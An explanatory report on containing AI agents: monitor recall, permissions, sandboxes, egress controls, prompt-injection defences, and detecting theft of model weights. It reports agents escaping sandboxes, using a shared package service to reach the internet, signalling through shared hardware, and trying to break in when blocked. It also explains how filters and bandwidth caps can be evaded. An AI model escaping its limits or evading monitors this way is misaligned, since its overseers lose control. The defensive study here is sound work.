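A company can measure how many of its alerts are real by investigating them. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the breaches the search missed. There are two main ways to estimate it.

One way to estimate recall, the share of breaches the search finds, is to plant test events. Suppose the retailer adds 200 artificial breaches to its logs without telling the people who review them, and the search finds 180. The estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The retailer has to add the events to the original logs. If it puts them straight into the reader's queue, it will measure only the second stage, the reader's review.

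The company should also plant events everywhere it stores transcripts. If Anthropic had planted one in each collection of cybersecurity tests before its July search, the search would have missed the one in the overlooked collection, and staff would have known that the search was incomplete. A monitor's recall is zero for any activity it does not cover, however well it does in tests. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for the 133 million contractor chats that The Next Web describes.

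Testing with planted events will overestimate how many breaches a monitor catches if the planted events are easier to detect than real breaches. In Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, so the simulations could provide many test events. But in all the harmful runs, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. A monitor that correctly accepted this reasoning in the simulations would make a mistake by accepting it in a real incident. Outside testers may think of cases that a monitor's developers would not. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company.

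The other way to estimate missed breaches is for a reviewer to carefully read a random sample of the transcripts the filter discarded. If none of *n* transcripts is a breach, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. Anthropic's first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 100,000 of them and found no breaches, there could still be about 14,000 among the rest.

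Sampling the riskiest transcripts more heavily gives a more useful answer. If 50,000 of the discarded transcripts came from hacking exercises on networked machines, and reviewers read 10,000 of those and found no breaches, the whole group would probably contain no more than about 15.

A company can also run two independent searches and compare the results. Suppose one finds 20 breaches, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20, so its recall is about 60%. If its 15 breaches are 60% of the total, the total is:

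15 / 0.6 = 25

Together the searches found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different breaches, so about two remain undiscovered.

The same method would give a total of four incidents for Anthropic's two searches, with none undiscovered. The July search found three, and the wider search found those three and one more. But these numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate, and the searches were not independent, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search. The method underestimates how many cases remain undiscovered when two searches tend to find and miss the same ones.

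Network logs could provide a more independent list of every test machine that contacted an outside address, because they would not depend on what the model wrote or which transcripts an agent selected. Staff could match each connection to a run and check whether the transcript search had included that run. If the logs covered the machines used in January, this comparison could have revealed the overlooked runs before anyone read a transcript. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

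## How can the systems an AI model reaches be limited?

Log searches miss some breaches and find others weeks late, so the retailer also has to limit how far a breach can spread. It can do this in layers, from the agent's own account to a firewall that the agent's machine cannot change. METR (2026), which invested more in security after some near-misses, describes similar principles for its own systems: central identity management, strong network isolation, minimal permissions and monitoring. The hardest thing to limit is what an agent can reach indirectly, through other services it is allowed to use.

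### Identities, permissions and keys

Each agent should have its own identity. This makes the logs clearer and lets the retailer give each agent different permissions. If the support agent shared an account with an agent that orders stock, the account would need both sets of permissions, and a malicious ticket could make the support agent place an order with a supplier.

Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. For the support agent, the retailer could replace access to the whole customer table with a single operation, "get the orders of the customer who opened this ticket". If the surrounding software fills in the customer number, the model cannot retrieve anyone else's orders, and the 02:31 query becomes impossible.

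Reading and changing data should be separate permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, offers three settings for a folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. A thief who copies a one-year key at a random moment can use it for six months on average, but a 15-minute key would last about seven minutes. Short lifetimes do not help if the thief still controls the agent, because the agent will keep receiving new keys.

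Keeping keys out of the sandbox altogether is safer. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the key and passes them on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for the web version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent holds a limited credential for the proxy. When the agent submits code, the proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted part of the project and then attaches the real key. An agent cannot leak a key it has never held, but it could still misuse the key through the proxy, so the proxy has to check what each request would do.

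### Containers and virtual machines

The next layer restricts which files and programs the agent can access. A container gives a program its own view of the files, running programs and network, but shares the host machine's kernel with everything else on that machine. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. gVisor, a tool for strengthening containers, handles most of a program's requests itself before they reach the host's kernel.

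According to Anthropic's deployment guide, the security of a virtual machine depends on the quality of its hypervisor and simulated hardware, so virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor. Their startup time and memory use also vary. Firecracker, a stripped-down system for servers, starts a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory use. But Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory for the Mac version of the coding tool Cursor, so its developers rejected them.

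Stronger isolation can make detection harder. Anthropic's Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and the company found that its business customers' security software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards but cannot monitor the activity live. A company that moves its agents into virtual machines should therefore have logs sent out of each machine as the agent works.

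File limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out any secret it can read. Without file limits, it could change the settings that restrict its network access.

### Controlling outgoing traffic

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's training did little to prevent this because the instruction came from its user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped it.

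The safest starting point is to block all outbound connections from the sandbox except those to destinations on an allowlist. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each requested destination against the list, forwards or refuses the request, and records the decision. If the sandbox's only connection leads to the proxy, a program that tries to bypass it fails to connect.

Small differences in how the list is written can change what an agent can reach. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers its coding agent Codex, an exact name permits only that site, a wildcard can permit all its subdomains, and a ban always overrides a permission. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also describes an option to allow only request types intended for reading. This reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it, because the address in a read request can also carry data.

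Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the site name that a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code could therefore reach sites outside the allowed list. A proxy that decrypts traffic gives better protection, but it is harder to set up and can read everything that passes through it.

Data can leak even through a permitted site. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its allowlist. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was permitted. It now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, and Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use everything the site offers.

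The last layer is a second network control, such as a cloud firewall that blocks all traffic from the agent's machines except to the proxy. A second control helps most if the two do not fail together, so no single administrator's password should give access to change both, and the agent's own account must not be able to change either. Building the two from different software also helps. In Anthropic's products, the custom proxy failed but the standard isolation tools did not.

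### Indirect reach

The retailer's firewall blocks the support agent from connecting to the internet, except to reach the services it needs. To find out what the agent can still reach, the retailer can draw the agent's permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from one system to another means that the first can send requests to the second. Suppose the agent is also allowed to use a package service, which stores software for installation, because it sometimes needs extra software to open customers' attachments.

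```
support agent ─┬─> ticket queue
               ├─> customer database
               ├─> mail server ─────> customers' mailboxes
               └─> package service ─┬─> internet
                                    └─> build server ─┬─> source code

└─> model weights
```

The package service downloads new software from the internet. It also notifies the build server, which assembles new versions of the agent from the source code and the weights.

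To compute the agent's reach, start with the systems it can contact directly, add everything those systems can contact, and repeat until nothing new appears:

| Round | Systems added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket queue, customer database, mail server, package service | 4 |
| 2 | Customers' mailboxes, internet, build server | 7 |
| 3 | Source code, model weights | 9 |
| 4 | None | 9 |

The agent has permission to use four systems but can reach nine. One of the nine is the internet, despite the firewall's ban.

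This is a worst case because it assumes that each service will do anything it can for whoever contacts it. In practice, some routes are harder than others. The mail server passes messages to customers by design. The agent would have to misuse the package service to reach the internet, and the build server as well to reach the weights. Counting the services an agent would have to misuse on each route shows which routes to close first.

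OpenAI's test agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could use a package service that had it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the agents broke into Hugging Face, they exploited this service to make it send internet requests for them.

The retailer can now remove a link and repeat the calculation:

| Link removed | Systems reachable | Internet reachable? | Weights reachable? |
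|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Package service to internet | 8 | No | Yes |
| Package service to build server | 6 | Yes | No |
| Both of these | 5 | No | No |
| Agent to package service | 4 | No | No |

If the package service has no internet link, it can supply only the packages that staff have already copied to it, which may be enough. Removing the agent's link to the service reduces the agent's reach the most, but then the agent cannot install anything.

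The agent's reach can grow without any change to its own permissions. Suppose the retailer removes only the package service's internet link, and somebody later lets the build server download tools from the internet. The agent can then reach all nine systems again, through the package service and the build server. So the retailer needs to repeat the calculation whenever any service's connections change.

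Agents can also extend each other's reach. If two agents can read and write files in the same service, they can leave messages there for each other, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. An agent without internet access could then ask one that has it to fetch something. Making shared services read-only removes the obvious channels, but a program without write access may still be able to signal, as Lampson's example of a file held open or closed shows.

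### Auditing permissions

An audit can reduce an agent's reach by comparing the permissions it holds with those it uses. The support agent's logs for 90 days might give these totals:

| Permission | Times used |
|---|---|
| Read one customer's orders | 900,000 |
| Send an email | 180,000 |
| Install a package | 12 |
| Read the whole customer table | 1 |
| Delete a customer record | 0 |

The retailer can withdraw the permission to delete records. If the 12 installations were all of the same three packages, the retailer can install those in advance and remove the agent's link to the package service, so that the agent can no longer reach five of the nine systems.

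The agent read the whole table only once, in the 02:31 query, and that read may have been a theft. An automatic tool that kept every permission found in the logs would still keep the permission to read the whole table. Someone has to find out why the agent used a rare permission before deciding whether to keep it.

The opposite mistake is to withdraw a permission that the agent will need later. If a product recall happens once a year on average, the chance that a 90-day log contains none is e^(−90/365), or 78%. Even a full year's log would contain none 37% of the time. For rare tasks like this, the retailer can withdraw the standing permission but let a manager restore it for an hour. This would delay the response to a recall somewhat.

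The audit has to cover the permissions in force, which can differ from any one settings file. Claude Code combines lists of writable folders from company, project and personal settings, so a user can add to the company's list. By default, if its sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, but a setting can make it stop instead.

Logs of refused requests show where the limits are too tight. OpenAI (2026) uses Codex's logs to see how often its network limits block the agent or prompt a user, then adjusts the limits. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises changing the sandbox's limits instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same exceptions.

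The retailer should also test regularly that blocked routes are still blocked, because gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in. A small program in the sandbox can try each forbidden destination every hour, both directly and through each permitted service, and raise an alert if any attempt succeeds. It should try a permitted destination too, because a network outage would also make every forbidden attempt fail. The program tests only the routes that somebody thought of, so a company also needs people or agents to look for new ones.

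Tight limits break ordinary work as well as rare tasks. Many basic steps in building and testing software need unexpected permissions, and Haugland found that Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands. They recovered much better once the error message included the limit responsible and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for permission.

A blocked agent may also look for a way around the limit. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without internet access, so it tried to break into the package service. A company that withdraws access should also withdraw the tasks that depend on it, or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish.

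### Sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents once relied mainly on asking their users for permission. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. A sandbox lets the agent work freely within fixed limits and ask only when it needs to go beyond them.

| Tool | Network access in the sandbox | Published effect on interruptions |
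|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approved sites only; asks about new ones | 84% fewer permission prompts |
| Cursor | Agent usually has to ask | Agents stop 40% less often |
| Codex | Off by default | None for the sandbox alone |
| Zed | Off by default | None |

The figure for Claude Code comes from Anthropic's internal use, and the one for Cursor comes from Haugland, who adds that about a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. OpenAI's documentation gives the default for Codex on a user's own machine. Zed, a code editor, also stops its agent's terminal from writing outside the project.

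Some companies now use a second model to review the remaining requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with this review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve requests themselves. Anthropic's equivalent wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions by Claude that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore treats it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

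### The changes of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced tighter limits in the last week of August 2026. OpenAI's changes mainly address indirect internet access, since it acknowledges that banning direct access was insufficient because agents could reach shared services that had other routes to the internet. It now prohibits direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research can use that service to fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.

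High-risk code must also run in virtual machines. One set of network controls operates at the sandbox, and an independent set covers the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share, and adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. It is also adding automated probes to check that the controls work, and a way for staff to halt all tests of a given type.

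Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and retired some shared services. The effort began in April, and most of this work was done before the July incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features.

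That effort had overlooked tests of the models, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. A review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through the sandbox, but found misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to new rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They must confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a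 task has none.

The rules also cover the wording of the prompt. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong. The second statement was false in the July incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that external tests have resumed with these rules in place.

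OpenAI's limits failed again on 20 September, when a model used a misconfiguration to get out of an environment that should have been offline. OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October and had teams of agents look for weaknesses. According to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors noticing, but they did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to communicate through shared hardware. Communication through shared hardware is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and a firewall would not block it.

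### Should risky tests be cut off completely?

Some experts want dangerous tests to run with no outside network connection. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that the right environment for the July tests was "completely air-gapped", or physically separate from the internet. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University suggested in Gold's *What went wrong* that engineers might have to fly to a data centre and plug in directly. She also wants companies to be able to cut a model's network access by hand. Disconnecting a system removes every route out over a network, including those that depend on flaws nobody has found yet.

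Developers reply that useful work needs outside software and data. OpenAI had provided the package service because some tasks required installing software, and it expected this to be safer than letting agents contact public sites. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that training uses many resources and tools and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Each change can add a link to the graph.

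Another objection is that isolation would burden companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. Justin Cappos of New York University told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to avoid security controls unless their competitors have them too. This is a better argument for rules that apply to all companies than for leaving the tests connected to the internet.

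Too much isolation can also make a test less informative. Punto Informatico's *I modelli AI scappano dalle sandbox e hackerano sistemi reali* warns that a company might release a model without discovering a dangerous ability that the restrictions had hidden. For example, a test with no websites cannot show how well an agent attacks them, although simulated sites can partly replace real ones.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and may still be motivated to get out. Cotra therefore also wants common standards and models that are not motivated to cheat. Better barriers would still give developers time to work on both.

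The compromise is a read-only mirror, a stored copy of the packages and web pages that agents need. A separate system collects the material from the internet, and the agents can read it but not add to it. The mirror must not fetch anything at an agent's request, because that would give agents another route out of the sandbox. If a package is missing, the agent must report it and wait for someone outside the sandbox to add it. OpenAI's original package service lacked both restrictions, so agents could write to it and make it contact the internet.

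In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it now trained its most advanced models this way, using an "offline world" of stored pages and simulated websites. OpenAI says that training and most testing do not need the live internet, according to ETV Bharat. That weakens the argument that such work requires a connection, although OpenAI first had to build a large collection of web content. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that Anthropic had cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

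OpenAI's researchers still control the experiments remotely, so its arrangement is not a complete air gap. Their connections belong in the graph too, and an agent that took over a researcher's account might have a route out. OpenAI plans to keep this training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to The Verge, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

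Mirrors suit training and testing better than everyday use. The retailer could give its support agent a mirror of approved packages, but the agent must still read today's orders and send email to real customers.

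## How can an AI system's outputs be restricted?

The support agent has to email customers, so the retailer cannot block its outgoing messages, but it can limit their form, content, destination, volume and effect. These limits matter most when a ticket contains hidden instructions from a stranger, because the agent may follow them.

### Five limits on the support agent

In most tickets, the customer asks where an order is. The retailer can answer these with a template instead of free text. The agent picks one of six delivery statuses, and software adds the order number and date from the database and writes the sentences. Because the agent only chooses among six statuses, it can put almost no stolen data in the reply. Some tickets still need free text, such as those in which a customer asks how to repair a zip.

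A content filter searches that free text for things it should not contain, such as keys, card numbers and other customers' details. Card numbers include a check digit that rules out nine in ten random numbers, which reduces false alarms. The filter can also compare each email with the customer database to check whether it names anyone other than the recipient. This would catch the error if a faulty tool returned the wrong customer's order.

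The software should take the destination address from the customer's account, never from the ticket or the model. The mail server accepts any message sent with the agent's credential, so it cannot enforce this rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes access to a system from authority for a particular action. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a link or an image can carry stolen data to an attacker, so the software should also remove links to any site except the retailer's own.

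The agents send about 2,000 emails a day, or 83 an hour. A cap of 20 emails an hour on each of the 40 copies would still allow 800 an hour in total. A shared cap of 300 an hour is tighter and leaves room for busy periods, and a size limit of 5 KB per email stops a single message from carrying a whole table.

The last limit is on acts that are hard to undo, such as paying a large refund, which a person should approve first. If 1% of tickets lead to such a refund, staff will have 20 requests a day, few enough to read properly. The payment system, not the agent, should show them the amount and recipient. The retailer can make other acts reversible instead. For example, if the software hides a closed account for 30 days before deleting it, nobody has to approve each closure.

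### Why hidden instructions are dangerous

A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts have authority. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that this becomes dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. The support agent meets all three conditions, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted text that tells the agent to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

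Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any one session. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending information.

The retailer could remove any of the three:

- Without private data, the agent could answer general questions from public help pages, but not questions about orders.
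- Without untrusted text, it could work from a category and an order number, which a separate model with no tools would extract from the ticket.
- Without the ability to send, it could write drafts for staff to check, which would take 2,000 decisions a day.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a web page that reproduces Meta's diagram, labels any combination of two of the rule's three properties "safe". This is too generous, because the rule aims only to prevent the worst outcomes. An agent with no access to private data could still send abusive emails if a ticket contained instructions to do so. Notes saved in one session can also carry a stranger's text into the next, so the boundary between sessions needs care.

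The retailer can get much of the benefit of removing one property by narrowing two instead. If the agent can read only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, and can email only that customer, a hidden instruction can at most make the agent send that customer their own data.

### Tracking where data came from

A more general defence attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before every tool call. The two best-known designs are CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES.

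CaMeL uses two models. The first sees only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted text but has no tools. In the retailer's case the customer's ticket is not trusted, so the request has to come from the retailer: "answer this ticket about an order". The first model might write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(58213)
orders = get_orders(ticket.customer)
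answer = ask_second_model("Answer the question", ticket.text, orders)
send_email(ticket.customer.address, answer)
```

If the ticket contains an instruction to export the customer table, the second model will read it but cannot act on it, and the program has no export step. The instruction can affect only the wording of the answer.

To protect the data that passes through the program, CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses these labels to allow or deny each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Suppose only customer A and staff may read A's orders, and only customer B and staff may read B's. Only staff may read a text based on both, because only they are on both lists. If a faulty program mixed the two sets of orders, the policy would stop it from emailing the result to A.

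*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which plans one step at a time so that it can react to what it finds. It stores untrusted results in named variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading them. If the planner needs information about the contents, it can query a second model that must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The answer to "Does this customer want a refund?" then gives the planner only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. An attacker can still control whether the answer is yes or no, so the refund needs its own limit.

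### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with instructions hidden in some of the data. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its policy checks reduced this to 21, and with the checks to none. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, which the researchers judged to be harmless or wrongly scored.)

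The checks also stopped useful work. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four groups fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of this loss was intended. For example, many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

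The security result is somewhat better than a company could expect in practice, because the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to choose its labels without knowing which attacks it will face.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and Gordon could not reproduce both results at once when they reran it on the banking tasks. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs. Turning the checks off about doubled the number of ordinary runs completed but let some attacks succeed. They also found ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's tracking, and noted that FIDES by design does not track some indirect leaks.

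Their own agent completed about as many tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It does this by letting the plan explicitly approve certain untrusted data for a stated use. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced that file. Labels cannot help there, because the user had told the agent to follow the file's instructions. The retailer would create the same problem by telling its agent to pay any refund requested in a ticket.

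*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents using five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn, however, that attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in larger tests.

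The remaining successful attacks happened when one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, and after that no attacks succeeded.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This was usually because the program had to be complete before any data arrived, so the agent could not add a step when a result showed that one was needed. The tests applied no policies on data, which would probably have reduced completion further.

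The designs also differ in price. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), 17 tasks on a simulated desktop cost $5.40 in model fees with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, because FIDES processed about 17 times as much input.

When an action fails a check, a company can ask a person whether to allow it, instead of refusing it outright. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with data tracking needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals than an ordinary agent while completing the same share of tasks.

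The retailer should lose less than these benchmarks suggest, because its tickets are repetitive. It can write and test one program for each common type of ticket and pass anything unusual to staff.

### How long it takes to copy a model out

Volume caps are especially useful for protecting model weights, because the weights are so large. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief needs:

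8 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

With a cap of one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, by which time the model may be out of date.

Compression weakens this protection considerably. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. They measured the 16-fold figure on a small model, and their results suggest larger models compress further.

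Time matters because every extra day is another chance to catch the thief. If the defender has a fixed probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief escapes notice for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The last column assumes that *p* is 1%:

| Weights | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 GB a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 22 hours | 1,000 days | 0.004% |
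| 16 times smaller | 83 minutes | 63 days | 53% |
| 100 times smaller | 13 minutes | 10 days | 90% |

A thief can also use many channels at once. If 100 servers may each send one gigabyte a day, the thief can take the uncompressed model in 10 days, or a copy compressed to a sixteenth of the size in 15 hours. The cap therefore has to apply to the total sent by all servers to all destinations.

Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden watermark in the weights. They found that it required few resources and was reasonably robust, but it only helps to identify a stolen copy after the theft.

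A small operator can set a low limit on total output. The retailer's limits of 300 emails an hour and 5 KB per email allow at most 36 MB a day. Stealing its 61 GB model by email would take more than four and a half years, or 17 days if the thief first made it 100 times smaller.

Anthropic introduced caps of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments where weights are stored and can block unusual traffic. They were among more than 100 security measures, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would have great difficulty copying a model out before being detected. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to find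 out how data was leaving its internal systems.

The announcement gave no figure for the bandwidth limits, and it is unclear how low they are now, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for Claude. Anthropic's accompanying report said that the first version of its new protections would almost certainly be imperfect. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a default block on outgoing traffic, which restricts where data can go but not how much can go to a permitted destination. Bandwidth caps are not yet a standard recommendation. RAND's table of controls for model weights, for example, does not include one.

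### Checking that the model wrote the answer

A large AI company cannot cap its total output at one gigabyte a day, because the answers it sends to customers can alone amount to hundreds of gigabytes. A thief who controlled one of its servers could hide pieces of a model's weights in the wording of those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this kind of theft.

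A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a probability, and the software picks one using numbers that it generates from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, text and seed should therefore get the same token. The check works as follows:

1. A trusted log records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate server secretly selects a random sample of the answers.
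3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each one and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It flags tokens that differ by more than normal computing error can explain.

The server can check a whole answer in a single pass, which is several times faster than writing it. The sample can also be small. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 100,000, or 0.02%, will include about 1,000 stolen-data messages.

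Because machines round slightly differently, the check has to accept more than one token at some positions. If it accepts *k* tokens at a position, a thief can hide at most log₂ *k* bits there. In the experiments, about 2% of positions were uncertain. With two acceptable tokens at each of those, a 500-token answer could hide about 500 × 0.02 × 1 = 10 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they calculated that the check would cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 times as long, or over 200 days if it would otherwise take one. The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. A company that produces millions of answers a day could investigate the alerts at the lower rate but not at a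 rate near 1%.

The result also depends on the thief not controlling the checking server, altering the log or predicting the sample. Every outgoing message must match a recorded prompt. The thief must have no other way to get data out, so the result does not cover stolen disks or covert channels such as the timing of messages.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) showed that the 2025 method's accuracy depends heavily on how suspicious tokens are turned into alarms. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, and the follow-up tested the simple rule of raising an alarm at the first token that the method classed as dangerous. In simulated sequences of 250 answers, this rule flagged at least 98% of the harmless ones and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

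The new method accumulates evidence from one answer to the next. In a simplified version, suppose that at most 10% of harmless answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The evidence starts at 1. The software multiplies it by 5.5 after an answer with a mismatch and by 0.5 after one without. For harmless traffic the average multiplier is:

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

Without a thief's changes, the evidence does not grow on average, and a theorem guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. If a thief's changes raise the share of answers with mismatches to half, the evidence typically passes 200 after about ten answers.

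The real method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, if the alarm threshold is 200 and the calculation allows for errors in measuring the normal rate. This limit holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to set up the method. In the simulations, the method raised no false alarms and detected every thief who did not know the seed, taking a median of 6 to 14 answers.

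Thieves who knew the seed did better. The method caught all of them on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but none on another at 0.030 bits. Copying weights at 0.030 bits per token would be slow, but a small secret such as a 256-bit key would need about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

### Disguised content and the cost of caps

Filters do badly against deliberate disguise. Rinberg and colleagues note that a thief can evade a filter for suspicious patterns by encoding the data differently, and can write text natural enough to pass a statistical check. Willison is also sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of prompt injections. If each injection has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 14 has a 51% chance of getting at least one through.

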